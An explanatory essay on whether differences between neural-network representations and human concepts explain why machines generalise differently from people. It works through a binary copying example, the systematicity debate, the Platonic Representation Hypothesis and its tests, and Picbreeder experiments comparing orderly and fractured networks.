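# Do neural networks' concept representations explain why machines and people generalise differently?

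## The claim and what it would take to prove it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. It learns its rules from examples instead of having them written by hand. People learn from examples too, but people and networks often respond differently in situations unlike those they learned from. Researchers disagree about why. Some argue that networks encode the world in patterns that only roughly match human concepts, so their abilities fail when the surroundings change. Others argue that the failures come from too little data and computing power, and disappear as both grow.

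The psychologists Thalmann and Schulz (2025) define generalisation broadly, as using earlier knowledge to respond to objects one has not observed before. Here, the generalisation gap means the difference between how well people and machines handle situations unlike those they learned from. Engineers also use the phrase for the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. A case is out-of-distribution if it differs systematically from the data a system was trained on.

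Researchers disagree about how wide the gap is. In Dwarkesh Patel's late 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. People do not always generalise better. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which humans and rats learned to sort stimuli by weighing two features together. Both learned the training items equally well, but on new items the rats kept their accuracy and the humans lost much of theirs, probably because people rely on simple rules even where none fits.

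### Training, representations and concepts

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a further function. To train the network, engineers choose a measure of error and run gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) points out that even a shallow network can in theory approximate any continuous function, given enough units, but that this doesn't guarantee training will find the right weights. For example, *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) reports that standard networks can express rules of the form "these two items are the same" but fail to learn them by gradient descent.

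A network's representation of an input or an idea is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, together with the weights that produce that pattern. A concept, such as "inside" or "symmetric", is a reusable mental or computational unit that groups cases and supports inferences about new ones. According to Freiesleben, concepts sort things (the Munich and London systems are both metros) and give whoever has them an ability. For example, a child has learned addition if she can solve moderately hard sums she hasn't seen before. This ability comes in degrees, since the same child may struggle with negative numbers.

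A correct label is much weaker evidence than it seems, because many features can produce it. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use the shape that defines each class, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It might instead use a typical sweater texture that people ignore, or an accident of the photographs, such as the background. The background would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. In a well-known case, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, the score on a test, from competence, the ability that the test is meant to measure. The distinction also matters for language models. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025) reports that when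 models solved a set of visual puzzles correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

### Kinds of novelty

New cases can be unlike the training data in several ways. The appearance may change while the task stays the same, as when a cow stands on sand instead of grass. Familiar parts may appear in new combinations, and handling these is called compositional generalisation. According to an old argument, anyone who can think of a blue block on a red one can also think of a red block on a blue one. The rules may change, as when a puzzle about the alphabet puts the letters in a different order. Or the whole task may be unfamiliar, so the solver has to work out the goal.

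These are human categories, and what is novel for a network depends on its training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solved games of the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards that were not in its training data, but it failed on a board one move from completion, giving its initial wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Only about one random board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained no games that started that close.

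The failure was therefore partly one of coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible cases the training data contain. Yet every training game passes through an almost finished board just before it ends, though the data leave that board implicit, as the result of a long list of moves. A learner with a reusable concept of "nearly solved" could have applied it at the start of a game. Both accounts of the gap, limited coverage and the lack of a reusable concept, therefore help explain this failure.

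### A network that copies odd numbers

A much smaller case shows the whole mechanism. The task is to copy a number from 0 to 15, written as four binary digits, so that 5 is 0101 and 6 is 0110. The training data contain only the eight odd numbers, all of which end in 1. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus devised a version in 1998 with five digits and training on even numbers, and the forum post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* mentions the odd-number version.

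Let the network be linear, with no layers between input and output. It computes the last output digit as

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

where x₁ to x₄ are the input digits, w₁ to w₄ are weights, and b is a constant term that the network adds whatever the input. Across the eight training examples the first three digits vary freely while the correct answer stays at 1, so a perfect fit requires w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = 0. Since x₄ is always 1, the only remaining requirement is

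w₄ + b = 1.

Copying (w₄ = 1, b = 0) and always writing 1 (w₄ = 0, b = 1) both fit the training data, and every mixture of the two fits it just as well.

Gradient descent determines w₄ and b in a way unrelated to copying. In every training example the last input digit and the constant term contribute in the same way, so each correction changes w₄ and b by the same amount. If both start at zero they remain equal, and training ends with both at 0.5 and zero training error. For the number 6, the first three digits come out correctly as 0, 1 and 1, but the last comes out as 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, where a person who has grasped "copy each digit" writes 0.

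Experiments with Marcus's version gave the same result. In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) trained a plain network on the sixteen even numbers below 32. Over 100 runs from random starting weights, it averaged 100% accuracy on those numbers and 12% on the odd ones. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every digit position, scored 100% on both.

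Marcus reported that people usually copy the unseen numbers without trouble. Mitchell and Bowers attribute this to people recognising 0 and 1 as the same symbols in any position and noticing that positions in the input line up with positions in the output. They expect that people too would find it much harder to extend the pattern to an unseen symbol if an experimenter replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols and shuffled the output order, so that !h*7@ became 8j?:y.

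One could object that 0.5 is not really a mistake, because the training data never settled what an even number should produce. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) concede that the task has no unique right answer, which is partly why many readers dismissed it. They reply that the same problem arises constantly in machine learning, because training examples typically vary in only some of the directions that later cases will. They also found four ways to repair the failure. The crudest was to swap the numerical codes for the two digits in a linear network with no constant term. The last input was then 1 throughout training, so its weight received all the credit, and the average squared error on the unseen numbers fell from 0.99 to about 0.00001. They call this trick "at best a cheap hack", but it changed only how the digits were coded, in both inputs and outputs.

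### The representation thesis, the scale thesis and their rivals

The representation thesis is that machines and people generalise differently mainly because networks' representations approximate human concepts poorly. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) give one version in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, in which people tend to form sparse abstractions that they can recombine and transfer, while statistical systems form patterns and probability distributions that generalise differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) go further in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* by claiming that representations ultimately determine how a network generalises. They suspect that ordinary training often yields a fractured entangled representation, in which a single concept exists in separate copies and unrelated concepts interfere with each other, and they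 expect generalisation to suffer where training data are sparse.

The thesis gets some of its appeal from a remark by the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, which Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues discuss. Dietterich argued that no method really extrapolates, and that methods that appear to are interpolating in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. If he is right, a better representation makes an unfamiliar case familiar.

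The scale thesis is that more compute and data close the gap without a new way of forming representations. Its defenders can point to the improvement across OpenAI's successive language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* summarises their argument that predicting the next word of any text is so broad a task that a good enough predictor could answer any question a person could, and that prediction improves smoothly with network size, training time and the amount of data. The post then raises two difficulties. First, GPT-3 already predicted the next word more accurately than people do without matching them at answering questions, so a defender has to say either that the highest achievable accuracy is far above the human level, or that the network develops the mechanisms of intelligence on its way there. Second, a lookup table would also reach any level of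 accuracy with enough data, so the thesis is interesting only if it concerns practical amounts.

The two sides disagree about whether networks need a different way of forming representations, but their theses are not exact opposites. One can believe that poor representations cause today's failures and that scale will fix them, a position Kumar and colleagues call representational optimism. One can also believe that scale closes the gap by filling in coverage, whether or not the concepts improve.

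Four other explanations compete with the representation thesis for the same failures:

- Coverage: the training data may contain too few cases of the relevant kind to settle the right answer.
- How new material is learned: people may simply extract more from each example, which Sutskever infers from their skill at mathematics and programming, fields too recent for evolution to have prepared them for.
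- Inborn knowledge: evolution may have equipped people in advance for seeing and moving, as Sutskever thinks likely.
- Memory during the task: a model may have a suitable concept and still fail because it, or its harness (the software that decides what it sees, remembers and can do during a test), loses track of earlier steps.

### Four links in the argument

Defenders of the representation thesis must show four things: that networks' representations differ from human concepts, that this difference predicts where networks fail, that changing the representation changes generalisation, and that rival causes don't account for the same facts.

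The copying network meets the first three requirements exactly. Its weight on the last digit, w₄, is 0.5, where copying requires 1. For any perfect fit to the training data, the error on even numbers equals the shortfall in that weight. Setting w₄ to 1 and the constant term b to 0 by hand repairs the behaviour. Adding a single even number to the training data also repairs it, because a perfect fit then forces b = 0 and hence w₄ = 1. So poor coverage in the training data explains why the network failed, and it caused the failure through the representation, but it does not explain why people don't need the extra example.

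*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) shows that some learning algorithms cannot extend a rule about two parts being identical unless their training covers virtually all possible inputs.

In large networks, no one can find the answer by looking at two weights, and each requirement needs its own kind of study. To find out whether a network's representations differ from human concepts, researchers inspect its internals and compare its similarity judgements with people's. These comparisons measure representational alignment, the degree to which a network and people treat the same things as similar. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: the part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must disrupt the concept's role in the output.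 Much of the inspection work he reviews meets the first condition only weakly and does not test the second. Even when a study does find a difference between a network's representations and human concepts, the difference may be harmless.

Behavioural tests show where networks fail, whether on recombined parts, altered tasks or unfamiliar puzzles, and theory can predict which failures a given representation should produce. A researcher who sees a failure and then infers a bad concept has not explained the failure, because it is the only evidence for the concept. Measuring the representation first and correctly predicting failures on tests not yet run would be much stronger evidence that the representation explains them.

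Only an intervention can show that the representation affects generalisation, and few interventions change the representation alone. When Mitchell and Bowers replaced their plain network with a convolutional one, they changed what it could represent but also built in prior knowledge about digits, so their result supports an explanation based on inborn knowledge about as well as it supports the representation thesis. The ideal experiment would change the representation and keep the data, training procedure and test conditions fixed.

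Ruling out rival causes requires controls like those used on Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans could not answer when the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading faces. Similar controls for networks vary coverage, memory aids or the amount of practice, and studies of learning compare how much people and machines gain from the same few examples. Thalmann and Schulz add that a fair comparison needs tasks from several domains that are new to both the people and the machines.

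Trends with scale are also evidence about the rival explanations, though they are easy to misread. If larger networks close the generalisation gap while their representations stay as unlike human concepts as before, that is strong evidence against the representation thesis. If the gap closes while the representations become more human, the thesis may have been right about what caused the gap but wrong about how to close it.

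## Theoretical arguments about what representations allow

### The systematicity argument

The copying network learned a separate rule for each digit, so learning three of them did not help it with the fourth. The cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that neural networks in general have a problem of this kind. They compared networks, or "connectionist" models, with "classical" models of the mind, which manipulate symbols as a conventional computer does. Both have internal states that represent the world, but only the states of classical models have parts and a grammar, as sentences do.

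Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with a property of language that they call systematicity. Native English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", whereas a tourist can memorise one line of a phrase book without knowing the next. They explain systematicity by reusable parts. Anyone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, "loves" and another noun phrase make a sentence, can understand both sentences. If each sentence were a single unit without parts, there would be no reason to expect someone who understood one to understand the other.

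Fodor and Pylyshyn then extend the argument to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Similarly, in an example from *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, people who can think that a blue block is on a red one can also think that the red block is on the blue one. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals, and would be surprised by one that could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but never the picture where the triangle is larger. They conclude that thoughts must have parts too. The same symbol for the blue block has to occur in both thoughts about the blocks, in a structure that shows which block is on top.

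A network could have one unit for "blue block on top" and another for "blue block underneath". Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected this design because the two units would have no more in common with each other than with a unit for "has a handle", so a network could acquire one of the thoughts without ever acquiring the other.

*Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by building a language-like symbol system out of their units, they only show what hardware a classical mind might run on. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement such a system, but objected that a network need not be systematic, whereas a classical system must be.

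The premise that human thought is systematic is less secure than the argument's logic. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are, and idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help with "kicked the bucket". If human thought is only mostly systematic, a network could generalise as well as people do without being perfectly systematic.

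### Binding roles to fillers

A direct reply came from Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He showed how a pattern of activity can record who does what to whom without a separate unit for each combination. The method treats a structure as a set of roles, such as "top" and "bottom", and of fillers that occupy them, such as "blue" and "red". Each role and each filler has its own pattern of numbers. For example:

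blue = (1, 2), red = (2, 1), top = (1, 1), bottom = (1, −1)

Simply adding the patterns for blue and red gives (3, 3) whichever block is on top. Smolensky's method first binds each filler to its role by multiplying every number in one pattern by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product. It then adds up the bindings:

blue on top: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

red at the bottom: (2×1, 2×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (2, −2, 1, −1)

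blue on red: (3, −1, 3, 1)

The same steps give (3, 1, 3, −1) for red on blue, so the two thoughts now differ. The network can also recover the parts. To find what is on top, it takes the four numbers for "blue on red" in pairs, multiplies each pair by the pattern for "top" and adds: 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, the squared length of the role pattern, gives (1, 2), which is blue. Using the pattern for "bottom" gives (4, 2), and dividing by 2 again gives (2, 1), which is red. According to Smolensky, this recovery is exact as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity. The drawback is the network's size, because it needs one unit for every pairing of a filler unit with a role unit.

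Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in a paper subtitled "Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work", which appears in Horgan and Tienson's collection *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*. Fodor (1997) repeated the objection in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. He described Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical trees, which raises the question of whether they are an alternative to symbols or another way of building them. Smolensky wanted many soft constraints to act on the whole pattern in parallel. He didn't want networks that merely run symbolic programs, which he expected to be as brittle as the programs themselves.

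Smolensky conceded a point that matters more for the generalisation gap than this dispute does. He designed his patterns himself, and he wrote that the learning rules of the time did not seem powerful enough for networks to find such representations of language on their own. That networks can encode structure doesn't show that training will find the encoding. In the comments under *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, its author similarly argues that networks could implement language-like representations, but that training seems more likely to produce ones in which nearness stands for similarity. A commenter objected that this argument would seem to rule out human brains as well. The author replied that a brain is not a blank slate trained by gradient descent. That reply may be right, but it shifts the explanation from representations towards two rival explanations, inborn knowledge and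 methods of learning.

### Programs, circuits and lookup tables

The same post also describes the problem as a difference between programs and circuits. A program can contain a variable, so one instruction, "for every position, copy the digit", handles numbers of any length, whereas a circuit needs a separate wire for each position. The post compares most neural networks to circuits, but adds that some people think transformers, the design behind current language models, are starting to reason with variables.

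The difference affects how much data a learner needs. Suppose the task is to copy a binary number of 30 digits:

| Learner | What training must determine | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | a separate answer for every number | 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion |
| Linear network with separate weights | 30 weights and a constant for each output digit | 31, if suitably varied |
| Network with one weight and one constant for all positions | two numbers | 1, if it contains both a 0 and a 1 |

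All three learners eventually copy perfectly, so their final accuracy can't show which of them has anything like the concept of copying, but the amount of data they need is good evidence.

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* applies this reasoning to language, using the example of a table that stores every passage in its training data along with the words that followed it. The table picks a next word in proportion to how often each word followed the passage it is given, or guesses at random if the passage isn't stored. With enough text and storage, its predictions become as good as the unpredictability of language allows. If reaching that limit were enough for general intelligence, the table would be generally intelligent too. The scale thesis therefore has to be about how quickly predictions improve, not the limit they reach.

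The copying example also shows why data and representations are hard to treat as rival explanations, because the representation determines how much data is enough. The post mentions systems that search for short programs and can learn to transform strings of text from about five examples. Its author thinks a strong bias towards simple rules makes this possible, and that the search takes too much computation for large problems.

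A 2026 note, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, proposes that a large language model (LLM) succeeds at a task exactly when its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models have seen far more data than any person but generalise worse, so a task's rarity should predict their success better than it predicts people's. The note's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly changed rules. A typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, while a typical model should be far better at chess. Bhatia's sliding-tile model failed on an easy but rare starting position, which fits the theory well.

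The one exception in the note is that models can do a rare task, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia, if it breaks down into common ones. According to the note, subtasks also explain why models tend to fail at software tasks that take people a long time. If each step has a 2% chance of being too unfamiliar, a ten-step task has an 82% chance of containing no such step, and a hundred-step task has only a 13% chance. This makes a task's length, difficulty and rarity easy to confuse.

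To test the theory, researchers would first have to measure how similar a task is to the training data without looking at whether the model succeeded. Otherwise, every success would count as proof that the task was similar enough. They would also have to decide in advance which tasks break down into common ones. New mathematical proofs are a hard case because nobody had written them down before, so a defender of the theory has to argue that they consist of familiar steps. Researchers could then give people and models pairs of tasks, one common in the training data and the other rare, that people find equally difficult when neither is new to them. If the models' scores fell no further than people's on the rare tasks, the theory would be wrong.

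Even a confirmed theory would leave open what makes two tasks similar for a network, and that depends on its representations.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect that training will find the right structure, whereas the arguments so far suggest it may miss it. The paper proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even in different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover the reality that produces them.

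Their three reasons are:

- Task generality: each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer of them can handle many tasks than can handle a few.
- Capacity: if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- Simplicity bias: a large network could fit its data in needlessly complicated ways, but training favours simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suppose that it does so more strongly in larger networks.

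They also prove convergence for an idealised world. In it, each medium records every event under a label of its own and loses nothing. A network learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the optimum, the similarity it assigns to two observations equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If each has a probability of 10%, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they actually do so 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6. Representing events in pictures or words doesn't change how often they coincide, so networks trained on either arrive at the same similarities, provided that neither medium loses information.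 Real media do lose some. Huh and colleagues point out that no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that their proof doesn't strictly hold in such cases.

To measure alignment between real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model places closest to it, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model places closest. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all the pairs. Better language models scored higher, but the highest scores were only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

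### Tests of convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size alone can raise some similarity scores. Measures that compare the overall shape of two representations give wider networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image to measure how high a score can go by chance. After the correction, language ability's correlation with one popular measure of overall shape fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while its correlation with shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances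 between those things.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that different models agree in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbour may be a vaguely related picture, and two models can share that neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

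A larger collection makes the test stricter, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the fall in agreement at least partly to this. Koepke and colleagues' own results partly support this explanation, because agreement held steady when they increased the number of neighbours along with the size of the collection. But pairs of models in the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the stricter test can't fully explain the fall. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

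Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when reasoning tests measure their ability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered the trend with better captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). With detailed captions written by people, alignment with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a broad knowledge test, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality mattered more than length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also reports that correcting for noisy captions changes both the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with scale.

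But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pairs, so their results support the trend only for broad categories. They also found no significant correlation between alignment and scores on school mathematics problems, so a language model can evidently improve at mathematics without its representations becoming more like a vision model's.

Two other criticisms concern what the scores mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but objects that it is unclear what they converge on. The supposed endpoint is the probabilities of events in the world, but these are not a representation, so representations can't converge on them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a unit activates for both wolves and snow, correlation alone can't determine whether it stands for "wolf" or for "wolf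 or snow". Two networks could match closely because both had learned the same accidental association.

### Convergence among models and convergence on human concepts

Networks can therefore agree with one another without agreeing with people. Every copying network that starts from weights of zero ends with w₄ = b = 0.5 and fails on even numbers. If simplicity means small weights, this is also the simplest solution, since the squares of w₄ and b add up to 0.5, compared with 1 for true copying. A bias towards simplicity can thus lead networks to agree on something other than the human concept. More varied training would correct them all, consistent with the argument from task generality.

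Large models learn from much of the same internet text and images, so they may share gaps and shortcuts as well as knowledge. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Some evidence connects convergence among models with convergence between models and people. Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from how often the colours occur together in images, and separately from language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched those that people perceive. Colour is a favourable case because people's judgements of it are easy to map, so these results provide little evidence about concepts such as "inside" or "symmetric". *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the link to people as a separate hypothesis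 and tests whether the factors that supposedly make models converge also bring them closer to activity in human brains.

### Identical outputs, different representations

Theory can show what a representation makes possible and what pressures act on training. It can't identify a network's representation from its answers. Consider two networks that copy a pair of digits, x₁ and x₂, through two internal units, h₁ and h₂:

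- Separate: h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and the outputs are h₁ and h₂.
- Mixed: h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are (h₁ + h₂)/2 and (h₁ − h₂)/2.

The separate network and the mixed network both give the right answer for every possible input, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them. However, if someone switches off h₁, the separate network gets only the first digit wrong, while the mixed network gets both wrong. Kumar and colleagues give a larger example, in which two networks draw the same image of a skull but have very different internal structures.

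While the weights stay fixed, two networks that agree on every input generalise equally well, however different they are inside. Their internal differences can matter once they learn something new, because correcting one digit in the mixed network may disturb the other. Networks that agree only on their training data may give different answers to new cases even before any further learning. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a shared mapping on the training data doesn't prevent networks from developing distinct representations. They expect simplicity bias to limit the differences in large networks, but experiments are needed to test this.

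## What is found inside trained networks

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues chose networks small enough for people to see every step between input and output. Each is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which draws a single picture one pixel at a time. It receives a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network once for every position produces the whole picture. It also produces a picture for each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output), showing how active the unit is at each position. A language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to record a unit's activity on all of them.

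The units apply various functions, including sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve has the same height at x and at −x, so one such unit can make everything that depends on it symmetrical. Suppose a network must draw two eyes, at x = 0.4 and x = −0.4. It could do so in two ways:

- Shared: one unit computes x², and another responds where x² is close to 0.16, which happens in both places.
- Separate: one unit responds near 0.4, and another responds near −0.4.

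Both designs can draw the same face. Changing 0.16 to 0.25 in the shared design moves both eyes outwards, to 0.5 and −0.5, whereas changing 0.4 to 0.5 in the separate design moves only one eye. The shared design is a small example of a unified factored representation, which encodes each concept once and keeps independent concepts apart. The separate design is fractured because it has two copies of what could be one rule.

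The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008 and let visitors breed pictures. It showed 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. The software made random changes to the parents' networks, sometimes adding a unit or a connection, and displayed the offspring. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. Visitors had no set target, so they followed whatever they found interesting.

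Kumar and colleagues converted the irregularly wired Picbreeder network that draws the skull into a standard layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights and using gradient descent to match the skull's colour at each of 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 training steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical. The second network's layers could have held the orderly Picbreeder weights, but training reached a different solution.

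In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early hidden units and persists through the later layers. Separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and the whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the retrained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

The effects of changing a single weight differ just as much. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, but the picture remains a skull. In the retrained network, changing one weight produces distortions that correspond to nothing recognisable. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the Picbreeder apple swings the stem around the top of the fruit, whereas in the retrained apple, weights that change the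 fruit's size also change the stem. Retraining with a more common type of unit gave similarly disorderly results.

### Why the order of learning might matter

Kumar and colleagues explain the difference by the order in which the two networks acquired their features. In Picbreeder's records of the skull's ancestors, symmetry emerged by chance early on, followed by a face with eyes and a mouth, and later by the skull. Each later feature therefore arose in a network that was already symmetrical. Gradient descent optimised directly for the finished skull, and nothing in the training led it to establish symmetry first.

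They suspect that something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Predicting calculus texts requires some arithmetic before the model has a reliable general method for it, so training may produce a special version of arithmetic for calculus. Children usually learn to count first and ignore calculus until they are ready for it. People can also reorganise what they already know, for example when they realise that two overlapping maps show the same place.

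The two skulls differ in more than the order of learning. Picbreeder also started with tiny networks and let them grow, used random changes instead of gradients, had no fixed target and relied on human taste. Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with a finished picture as its target and nobody choosing, and it produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. Evolution alone is therefore not enough to produce a tidy network. But the experiment removed the human choices and introduced a target at the same time, so we can't tell which change made the networks larger.

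Human choice in particular could explain why the units match human concepts. Visitors saw the results of random changes and kept the pictures they liked. A network would produce more offspring worth keeping if changes to its weights altered meaningful features, such as the width of a mouth, than if they scrambled the picture. Over many generations, this would favour networks organised around features that people care about. If so, the skull shows that a network can contain something like human concepts, but not that a network would develop them without human selection.

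*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, chose which pictures to breed. Earle and colleagues judged the resulting collection less evocative and less diverse than the human one. In one human lineage, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The models reached a car in smaller steps, from an abstract bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The study covered the pictures and their ancestry but not the networks' hidden units. Inspecting those units would be a good test of the role of human taste, since tidy networks bred by machines would show that people are not essential to producing them.

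Gradient descent can also do better with different wiring. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that Picbreeder's networks have unusually few connections. They kept the skull network's wiring, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained it again. Some units now showed symmetrical patterns, although the result was less orderly than the original. Since the wiring came from human-guided breeding, it may have preserved part of the original organisation.

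Their other method, which needs no wiring from Picbreeder, trains a fully connected network, finds units in the same layer that behave almost identically, removes one of each pair and retrains the rest. For the skull, this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and made symmetrical patterns appear. Do and colleagues then changed each remaining weight in turn and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. It did for some weights, but for none in the networks that three standard pruning methods had cut to the same size. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

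These results weaken the claim that a network must learn symmetry first, because removing duplicates afterwards also helped. They also suggest that gradient descent on these pictures often produces fracture but doesn't have to. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to add a term to the training error that encourages regular internal patterns.

### Could the disorder be an illusion?

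The retrained skull might look disorderly only because its units are the wrong things to look at. The digit-copying network with mixed units looks tangled because one unit holds the sum of two digits and the other holds their difference. Adding and subtracting the units' values separates the digits again. This is a change of basis, which expresses the same information in different coordinates.

Kumar and colleagues answered this objection in two ways. First, they recombined each layer's units by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. The retrained skull then looked slightly more organised, but still far less so than the Picbreeder skull. Second, because no one can try every possible recombination, they varied the weights together in random directions instead of one at a time, a test that doesn't favour any particular set of rotated coordinates.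 The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the retrained skull still lost its structure. These results make a hidden rotation an unlikely explanation, but they don't exclude more complicated rearrangements.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a more general form of this objection in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that if rewriting a network changes a measurement but not what the network computes, the measurement describes how the network is written and not the model itself. For example, a common type of unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output the same, but adding 0.1 to one of the incoming weights then affects the output only half as much. A count of how many weights can change without spoiling a picture may therefore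 depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

However, the way a network's weights encode its function does matter for further learning, because gradient descent adjusts those weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this by comparing Picbreeder networks, which have unified representations, with fractured networks trained by gradient descent. The Picbreeder networks better resist catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old abilities when a network learns something new.

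### From one skull to a language model

The skull experiment does not measure the generalisation gap, because the networks produce the same picture and training covered every pixel in it, leaving no new cases on which to compare them. Their outputs differ only when someone alters the weights. Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as a miniature of everything a language model can do, with each pixel standing for one question and its answer. In that analogy, a model could answer every question correctly and still be hard to build on.

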